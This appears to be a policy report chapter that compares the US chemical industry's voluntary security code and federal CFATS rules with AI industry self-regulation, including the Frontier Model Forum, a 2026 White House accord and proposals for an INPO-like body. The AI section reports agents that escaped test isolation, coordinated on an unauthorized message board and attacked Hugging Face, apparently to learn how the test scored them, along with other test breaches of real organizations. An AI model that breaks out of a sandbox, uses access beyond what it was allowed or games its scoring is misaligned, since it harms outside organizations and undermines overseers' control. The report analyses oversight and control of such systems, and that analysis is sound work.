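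| What evidence shows an effect? | Exercises exposed weaknesses that plants then fixed, and one plant did better when the NRC tested it again. Nobody knows what a more independent team would have found. |

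## A security code with outside verification: the US chemical industry

In 2002 the American Chemistry Council (ACC), the main trade association of US chemical makers, made good site security a condition of membership, which INPO, WANO and WINS do not do. It told its members to work out how terrorists might attack their plants, fix the weaknesses and have an outsider confirm the repairs. The ACC added these rules to Responsible Care, a program it had started 13 years earlier to deal with pollution and accidents.

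### Responsible Care before outside checks

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade association codes, argues that associations impose such codes where the public thinks an industry lacks self-control. The American Chemistry Council (ACC), then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it.

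Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices. They set out what a company had to organize without requiring specific results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose its own target and could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

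This made Responsible Care a good test of whether an industry code can work without penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies. They used a public database of the toxic emissions that factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the facilities.

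The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is far more harmful than a pound of isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. They divided the amount released by the smallest spill that companies must report to the government, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released ten pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. The researchers then estimated the normal score for a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry. If the estimate was 8, the plant was dirtier than its peers. They averaged the differences between actual and estimated scores across each company's plants and tracked them from year to year.

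Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved no faster than nonmembers, and in some models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. However, this stricter model provided little evidence either way because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

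King and Lenox concluded that some members were free-riding, since dirty companies had the most to gain from the label and nobody inspected them. But their models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and nonmembers began improving faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to companies outside it. If so, the program did some good that would count against it in a comparison of members with nonmembers.

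When the study drew press coverage in 2002, the industry replied that it had replaced the program's old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The ACC also gave its members until December 2005 to have independent auditors certify that their headquarters followed Responsible Care.

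King later took a more favorable view of the program. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that a federal report credited his research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise, and that successful programs often use third parties to check compliance. That credit is not evidence that plants became cleaner. The data in the 2000 study end nine years before the certification deadline, so they cannot show whether certification solved the problem. They also cover only pollution, which outsiders could measure because the law made companies publish it, while no public database records how well chemical plants keep intruders out.

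### What the Security Code required

The ACC adopted the Responsible Care Security Code in June 2002, nine months after the September 11 attacks. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003) describes how it worked:

1. Each company ranked its sites by how hard they would be to attack, how much harm an attack could do to people nearby, and how attractive a target they were.
2. It assessed each site's weaknesses by imagining attacks on it, using a method from a federal laboratory, an engineers' institute or an approved equivalent.
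3. It made the improvements that the assessment called for.
4. At all but the least dangerous sites, an outsider verified that the improvements were in place.

The ranking put each site in one of four tiers, and the most dangerous sites had the earliest deadlines. The table uses figures from GAO's *Protection of Chemical and Water Infrastructure* (2005).

| Tier | ACC sites (approximate) | Assessment due | Improvements due | Verification due |
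|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greatest potential harm nearby) | 100 | December 2002 | December 2003 | March 2004 |
| 2 | 350 | June 2003 | June 2004 | September 2004 |
| 3 | 550 | December 2003 | December 2004 | March 2005 |
| 4 (no significant harm off site) | 1,000 | December 2003 | December 2004 | Not required |

The verifier could be an insurer's representative, a local police officer or a firefighter. The code did not require this person to check whether the company had assessed the site properly or whether the improvements were good enough. Suppose a company with a riverside plant considers only access by road and installs a stronger gate. The verifier would confirm that the gate was there, and the plant would pass even if anyone with a boat could reach the storage tanks.

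The separate audits for Responsible Care certification went somewhat further, because they assessed each company's security program and whether it had corrected problems. But they were periodic reviews of how a company managed security, and did not include attempts to break into a plant.

Still, the code avoided the problem of secrecy, which makes nuclear operators reluctant to accept reviews. A local police officer could check the new fence, and the ACC needed to know only that someone had checked it. Decker and Rauhut later proposed dividing information in a similar way for nuclear power.

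### Quick progress, by the industry's own account

The ACC reported that all of its roughly 2,000 sites had finished their assessments by May 2004. It also said that every tier 1 site had completed its improvements and verification. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2006) cites the ACC's estimate that its members spent $2 billion on security in the four years after September 11. No federal law required most of this work.

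GAO's visits provide only limited support for these claims. For its 2005 report, it visited ten chemical sites that had volunteered. All ten said they had completed their assessments, and eight said they had finished their planned improvements, but GAO did not check. Seven of the ten also had to follow Coast Guard security rules because they were on navigable water, so the code was not the only reason for their security work.

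Workers were less impressed. In 2004 a chemical workers' union surveyed its members at 189 sites with large amounts of hazardous chemicals. Only 38 percent of respondents thought their company had prepared effectively to respond to a terrorist attack, and 28 percent said nobody at their site had received training for one since September 11. The survey was not limited to ACC members, and it asked more about emergency response than about fences and guards. But it suggests a site could complete its physical improvements without its staff knowing what to do in an attack.

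The ACC put little pressure on members that fell behind. In March 2005, about 10 percent of its member companies were still working on verification for their tier 2 sites, more than five months after the deadline. The ACC offered them help and monitored their progress. GAO had found in 2003 that the ACC had no mechanism to make members comply with Responsible Care, and that as of April 2002 it had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

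The National Association of Chemical Distributors was stricter. It hired one auditing company to visit each member every three years and added security to the checks in 2002. By the end of 2005 it had expelled 20 companies for not meeting its requirements, and it still had 253 members. A trade association can evidently expel companies without collapsing, although those 20 companies could presumably go on selling chemicals.

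Members can also change the rules. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA), which represents mostly smaller companies, adopted the ACC's code in December 2002 but replaced Responsible Care with its own program in October 2005. The new program kept the security assessments and still required outside verification at sites with large amounts of the most hazardous chemicals.

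### Seven percent of the hazardous sites

ACC members had more than 85 percent of US capacity for making basic chemicals, but they owned relatively few of the places where a chemical release could kill people. About 15,000 US sites held enough of certain toxic or flammable chemicals to fall under EPA's accident prevention rules. ACC and SOCMA members together owned about 1,100 of them, or 7 percent.

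The others included many sites that were not chemical plants, such as waterworks, refineries, fertilizer dealers and refrigerated food warehouses. An EPA official told GAO that the largest quantities of the most dangerous chemicals were at sites that used them rather than sites that made them. In the worst case, an accident at any one of 123 sites could expose more than a million people to toxic gas.

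Some other trade associations wrote security codes or guidelines, but most did not require outside checks, and a company could avoid any code by not joining the association that wrote it. The ACC came to favor a federal law. It told GAO that every chemical site should have to take the steps its members were taking. A law would also have stopped competitors outside the association from free-riding on its members' spending.

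### Federal rules, 2007–2023

Congress authorized federal security rules for chemical sites in 2006, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. These rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), took effect the following year under the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

CFATS required many of the same steps as the ACC's code. Companies reported their dangerous chemicals, and those with high-risk sites had to assess those sites and write and carry out security plans. But the rules also applied to companies that belonged to no association. The government decided which sites were high-risk, and its inspectors visited them. Companies could also have employees and visitors checked against the federal list of suspected terrorists, which a trade association cannot do.

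The Coast Guard had already accepted the ACC's code as one way to meet its security rules at ports, but it also inspected the sites itself. After its inspections began in 2004, it took 312 enforcement actions against 98 owners and operators and restricted operations at 29 of the more than 2,900 sites it regulated. CFATS also let companies follow an alternative security program instead of the standard site plan.

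ISHN's *GAO* (2015), a trade magazine article, reports that DHS was tracking about 37,000 sites but had not been verifying what companies told it about the risks there. A company that understated its risk might therefore have avoided the stricter requirements, much as a careless ACC member could have ranked its own site too low.

### The rules lapse

Congress had to renew CFATS periodically. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409–1 to extend it for two years, but a senator blocked the bill on July 26 and the program expired two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). About 3,300 high-risk sites no longer had to follow the rules, according to a government notice quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023).

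The senator was Rand Paul of Kentucky. Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) reports that he wanted to add a measure against duplicate federal programs and argued that every company already had an incentive to protect its chemicals. They do, but as with nuclear operators, the incentive may be too weak, because a plant's owner would bear only part of the harm from an attack.

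Many of the affected companies wanted the rules back. The ACC supported CFATS, as did the distributors' association, whose head said that private companies could not check people for terrorist ties on their own.

After four months, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran CFATS, estimated that 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals, about 36,000 employees had not been checked against the terrorist database, and its inspectors had missed hundreds of visits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*. CISA was asking Congress to restore its powers, so it had reason to emphasize the danger. The figures also measure the loss of oversight and don't show whether sites became less secure, because a site could keep its guards and fences without an inspector.

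Three years later the program had still not returned, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. CISA offers voluntary help through its ChemLock program, but staff cuts have weakened the agency's links with companies. In GAO's *Chemical Security*, published on September 8, 2026, some industry representatives said they had less contact with CISA about security weaknesses because experienced staff had left. GAO recommended that CISA give companies a way to vet their staff voluntarily. This would restore a useful service, but companies could choose not to use it.

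### Did the voluntary code fill the gap?

Before federal rules took effect in 2007, the code filled a small but important part of the gap. By the ACC's account, about 100 of its members' most dangerous sites had made improvements and passed an outside check by 2004. The association could act quickly because it didn't need a vote in Congress, and its members could not openly refuse without risking their membership. But it had no power over the waterworks and warehouses that never joined.

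The code could not have replaced CFATS after 2023 either. Even if all 1,100 hazardous sites that belonged to the ACC and SOCMA in 2005 had been among the 3,300 high-risk sites of 2023, the code would not have covered two-thirds of the 2023 sites. The comparison is rough because membership changed over those 18 years and the two lists used different criteria. A company that kept following the code would also have lost access to the terrorist watchlist and federal inspections.

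The code may still have softened the effects of the lapse. A company that had built fences and trained guards to satisfy its trade association was unlikely to undo that work when the federal rule expired. The greater risk is that security declines gradually as equipment wears out and budgets tighten, especially at companies that had improved only because the government required it.

### The six questions

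| Question | ACC Security Code | Federal standards (CFATS), 2007–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | Every ACC member, but companies could stay out of the ACC. | Every site that the government classed as high-risk, about 3,300 in 2023. |
| Who inspects? | Insurers, police or emergency responders confirmed improvements at the more dangerous sites. Auditors reviewed company management. | Federal inspectors. |
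| Who sees the result? | The company and its verifier. The ACC received reports of completion and planned to publish overall percentages. | The company and the government. |
| What follows a bad result? | Help from the ACC and possibly expulsion, though it had expelled nobody by April 2002. | The government could enforce the rules until they lapsed. |
| Who pays? | Member companies, with federal grants for some sites at ports. | Companies paid for their own security, and taxpayers for the inspectors. |
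| What evidence shows an effect? | High completion rates and spending, mostly as the industry reported them. The pollution study predates the code. | Mainly counts of sites, inspections and people vetted. |

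## AI industry forums measured against the nuclear cases

The companies that develop the most advanced AI models have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members exchange information about threats and pay for guidance and research. The Forum doesn't inspect members, so it resembles WINS more than INPO or the chemical industry's code. In 2026, after AI agents had broken into real organizations during tests, several developers called for outside audits and later for laws.

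### Six companies and $3 million

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the Frontier Model Forum with a joint announcement in July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined ten months later, according to the Forum. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, named the same six members in testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026).

A company can join the Frontier Model Forum only if it can develop or deploy frontier models on a large scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least a year. Applicants must also show a commitment to safety and a willingness to contribute, according to the Forum's *Membership*.

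Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its revenue was $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The 2025 figure works out at $500,000 per member, while INPO's members pay about $5 million each on average. The Forum could not afford anything like INPO's inspections on that budget, although its members include some of the richest companies in the world.

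Each of the Forum's six members has a representative on its board. Most work on policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. By contrast, INPO's board consists of chief executives, who can order a plant to change how it works. A policy director who hears worrying news at a Forum meeting has to persuade someone else at their company to delay a product.

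The Frontier Model Forum says it does not lobby. Much of its work is publishing, and it lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports under *Publications* up to July 2026. A 2024 brief, *Foundational Security Practices*, describes how companies were protecting their models at the time. In June 2026, the Forum published a brief on security practices for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. About five weeks later, a member company's agents attacked an outside organization. Guidance like this is useful, but the Forum cannot tell from publishing it whether members follow it.

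The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research program that the Forum's four founders set up with several philanthropies. The fund has awarded more than $9 million in two rounds of grants. One grant paid for a 322-question test of whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. Developers and governments can use the test to compare models, but each company decides what to do about a worrying score.

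### What members tell one another

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three categories:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent
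- threats, such as people trying to steal a model or tamper with it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, computer attacks and models acting on their own

If one member finds a phrase that gets its model to write attack software it would normally refuse to write, the member can send the phrase to the others to try on their own models. Under the agreement, they can use the phrase to improve their safeguards, tests and monitoring, but not for purposes unrelated to safety and security. The Forum has set up legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law.

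AI developers may find this kind of exchange easier than nuclear operators do. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and fixing software can be much quicker than building a new wall. The exchange is private because an attacker could use a leaked jailbreak before every company had blocked it.

The agreement so far covers only members of the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* announced a plan to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies, and reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. By May the Forum was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. The claim is plausible, but the Forum gave no examples or figures, and outsiders can't check it.

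Members may also hold back their most embarrassing information because the agreement is voluntary, even though its categories are broad enough to include an agent that escaped from a test. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report an incident, so it wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reports to government. INPO handles the same problem more firmly by making sure that the regulator learns of violations.

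The Frontier Model Forum's latest project is a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help computer attackers. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Executives from five members endorsed the scale in the announcement, which quotes nobody from Meta. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. WINS cannot expect sites that rate themselves to do the same.

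Other groups do some of the same work. Google and other technology companies launched the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024 to develop guidance and open-source tools for securing AI systems. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government proposed a center for critical infrastructure operators to share information about AI threats. Meserole advised Congress in 2026 to strengthen existing channels instead of creating entirely new ones, arguing that this would be faster. His organization runs one of the existing channels, so he had an interest in Congress following this advice.

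### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

The agents were taking a test of their computer attack skills, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test scored them.

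On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests going back to April, and said the tests had been misconfigured (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

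An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Piper Alderman's summary of the official review.

The Australian case shows that one AI company's failure can create burdens for the others. On November 10 the government released the review's recommendations and announced mandatory security rules for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. Companies would have to accept independent evaluations and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government had not yet published a draft law or decided which models the rules would cover, but OpenAI's competitors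 already faced new obligations because of what OpenAI's agent had done.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), another law firm's summary, links the growing pressure from federal agencies to the break-ins. But Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot be its only cause.

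In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj writes that AI companies are "hostages of one another," much as Rees described nuclear operators. He adds that if one AI company releases a risky model, others may feel they have to follow. Nuclear utilities hardly faced this danger, because they did not lose customers when a plant in the next state let its operators sleep on the job.

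The Forum's work so far addresses only part of this problem. A scale for jailbreaks helps when a person tricks a model into doing something harmful, but at Hugging Face the agents acted during their own developer's test. An outside reviewer could have helped by checking in advance whether the agents were cut off from the internet and from each other, and whether anyone would notice if they weren't.

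### Embedded evaluators and a White House accord

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

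An evaluator who works at a company every day can learn what a visiting team would miss, such as which warnings engineers have stopped reading. The value of this arrangement depends largely on who chooses and pays the evaluators and whom they may tell about their findings. If the company can end the contract when it dislikes a finding, the evaluators have the same conflict of interest as Wackenhut's mock attackers.

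OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also discussing a new body. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for an organization that would test the most powerful models before their public release, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies. Their talks had begun before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body had a name by the end of September.

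FINRA would be a much stronger model than the Forum. Federal law requires most US brokers to belong to it, and FINRA can fine them or bar them from the business. Without a similar law, an AI authority could test only the companies that agreed to be tested. It would also cost far more than the Forum, because Hassabis wants it to hire world-class staff and have enough computing power for large-scale tests. He expects the industry to pay most of the cost, which would give the authority a reason to please its largest contributors.

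On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, were not among the signers, while Nvidia and xAI signed without belonging to it. The companies agreed to meet regularly, establish safety standards and set up four layers of control, which Baker Botts describes:

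1. Controls during training and use track whether a model is behaving as intended and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
3. Outside auditors assess whether the first two layers function properly.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the audit reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

The fourth layer addresses a weakness INPO had at Peach Bottom, where its warnings reached the board late. The third layer could have the same weakness as the chemical industry's security code, since an auditor may confirm that every control works and still miss a danger that none of them covers. The promised safety standards are therefore important, because they could specify what the controls must cover.

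The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. The accord may have a little more force than the nuclear industry's summit promises because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public. A signer that advertised outside audits and then skipped them would take a legal risk. The administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

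### From promises to requests for a law

Two months later, some of the companies asked for compulsory rules. On November 30, Amodei urged Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article. He also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and that the government be able to block training or releases. He argued that only a law could make every company comply. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold.

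Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that both companies cited their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Such pauses set a company back, which makes the appeals for stricter rules more credible. But each company decided by itself when to pause and resume, and a competitor could use those weeks to catch up.

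The chemical industry had likewise moved from a voluntary code to supporting a federal law. AI has no such law yet. Senator Maria Cantwell published a plan on October 7 under which a federal agency would write safety standards and independent auditors would check powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, developers would also have to report incidents such as losing control of an agent. Senators left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI bill. Ya Libnan's reprint reported no new laws and "no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, and it mentions no launch of the proposed standards authority.

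### Proposals for an AI version of INPO

The most direct proposal comes from David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, in his Los Angeles Times opinion article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). Victor separates two jobs of regulation. One is to learn about new risks and teach companies how to avoid them, which INPO does through peer review. The other is to set binding rules and punish companies that break them. He wants the large AI developers to build a consortium for the first job, starting with a few big companies working in the United States and expanding later.

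Victor thinks Amodei's embedded evaluators would do work similar to INPO's but without its independence. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prioritizes independence. He argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need outside standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential but asks whether companies can act before they lose credibility.

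INPO began under conditions that AI developers don't share, and critics have raised several objections to copying it.

**Competition.** American utilities hardly competed in 1979 because most sold power to captive customers in their own territory, so they lost little by lending an engineer to inspect another company's plant. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a visiting engineer could bring back a training method worth a lot of money. Victor accepts that few companies would lend key employees. He suggests that the consortium hire its own reviewers, and believes enough top engineers worry about AI safety to fill the jobs.

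Reviewers could also avoid seeing a company's most valuable secrets. To check whether a test environment is properly sealed, they need to see its network connections and logs, but not how the company trained the model. Nuclear security reviewers could divide up their work in a similar way.

Competition also makes caution expensive. Suppose an extra month of testing would lower each of five developers' chance of causing a disaster by one percentage point, and a disaster at any of them would cost every developer $20 billion in lost business and new restrictions. A company that tests for the extra month alone reduces its own expected losses by $200 million but loses $1 billion in sales to the other four. If all five do it, none loses customers to a rival. Each gives up perhaps $100 million in postponed sales and avoids $1 billion in expected losses, because all five are less likely to cause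 a disaster.

The numbers are invented, but they show why Amodei and Altman want shared limits and why a voluntary body might struggle to deliver them. Any one of the five could gain even more by releasing its model on time while the others tested theirs.

An agreement among the five companies to delay their models could violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict competition, for example by jointly limiting what they sell. Good intentions may not protect them. Even sharing security information raises legal questions, and Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law. The Forum has reduced the risk by limiting its agreement to specific kinds and uses of information.

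That approach suits reviews and warnings better than a joint slowdown. If Congress imposed the same waiting period on every company, the companies would not need to agree on one. A body modeled on INPO could reduce its legal risk by inspecting how members test their models and leaving release dates to each company or to the government.

Smaller companies have a related complaint. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He supports guardrails but objects to his larger rivals writing them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, argued that Amodei's rules would impose fixed costs that only big companies can absorb. The chairman of the FTC has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

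These warnings deserve attention because firms have often joined industry bodies for reasons other than safety. Stricter duties could apply only to the most capable models, though safety advocates point out that smaller ones also carry risks, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Outsiders could also hold most of the seats on the boards that decide on standards, as they do on INPO's accrediting board.

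AI developers have no equivalent of NEIL, the mutual insurer that gives INPO's evaluations financial consequences. Large customers might apply some of that pressure, as the British government did when it required suppliers to adopt basic computer protections. A bank or a government department could ask for proof of an outside review before buying access to a model. A developer that earns its money elsewhere, or gives its models away, would not face this pressure.

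Good practice for running AI agents is not yet settled. By 1979 utilities had run reactors for two decades, and INPO's evaluators could compare a plant with good ones they had seen. Nobody has comparable experience of running thousands of highly capable AI agents. Eight of the Forum's 18 issue briefs have "preliminary," "emerging" or "early" in their titles. An inspector who scored companies against such guidance might reward the wrong things. Victor warns that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than no review.

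His answer is to treat the body as a way of learning and to expect its methods to change with the technology. Some of the necessary practices are also older than AI, such as separating a test system from the internet and keeping records of what it does. Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests for its break-ins, and a competent reviewer could look for that kind of mistake now, without waiting for a mature science of AI safety.

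The NRC's power to close a plant backed INPO's warnings. Victor suspects that AI's biggest problem may be that the US government can no longer credibly threaten to step in. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, emphasizes the need to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. A consortium would do little to address that concern, because its members would decide for themselves how much risk other people should bear. If the Australian plan becomes law, it could provide some of the missing government authority, at least over companies that want to do business there.

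Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, but no AI body includes all the important developers, and Chinese companies belong to neither the Forum nor the accord. Outsiders can also copy some of what members build. Meserole told Congress about companies that use distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of a more powerful one. The new model can gain many of the original's abilities without its safeguards. Victor would begin with the American companies anyway, because a few of them control most of the frontier market. It took Chernobyl to bring nuclear operators together in WANO, and Victor doubts that any AI incident so far has been serious enough to do the same for AI companies.

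### The six questions

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | Nobody. Six companies have joined, and others must meet its criteria. | Nobody. Six companies signed. |
| Who inspects? | Nobody inspects members. | Each company's own team, followed by outside auditors. |
| Who sees the result? | There is no inspection result. Members see the threats and weaknesses that others choose to share. | A committee of the company's board. |
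| What follows a bad result? | The Forum has announced no penalties for poor security. | The board committee should make managers fix the problem. The accord sets no penalty if it doesn't. |
| Who pays? | Members, whose fees brought in about $3 million in fiscal year 2025. | Presumably each company. |
| What evidence shows an effect? | The Forum reports improvements at member companies but has published no details that outsiders could check. | None by early December 2026. |
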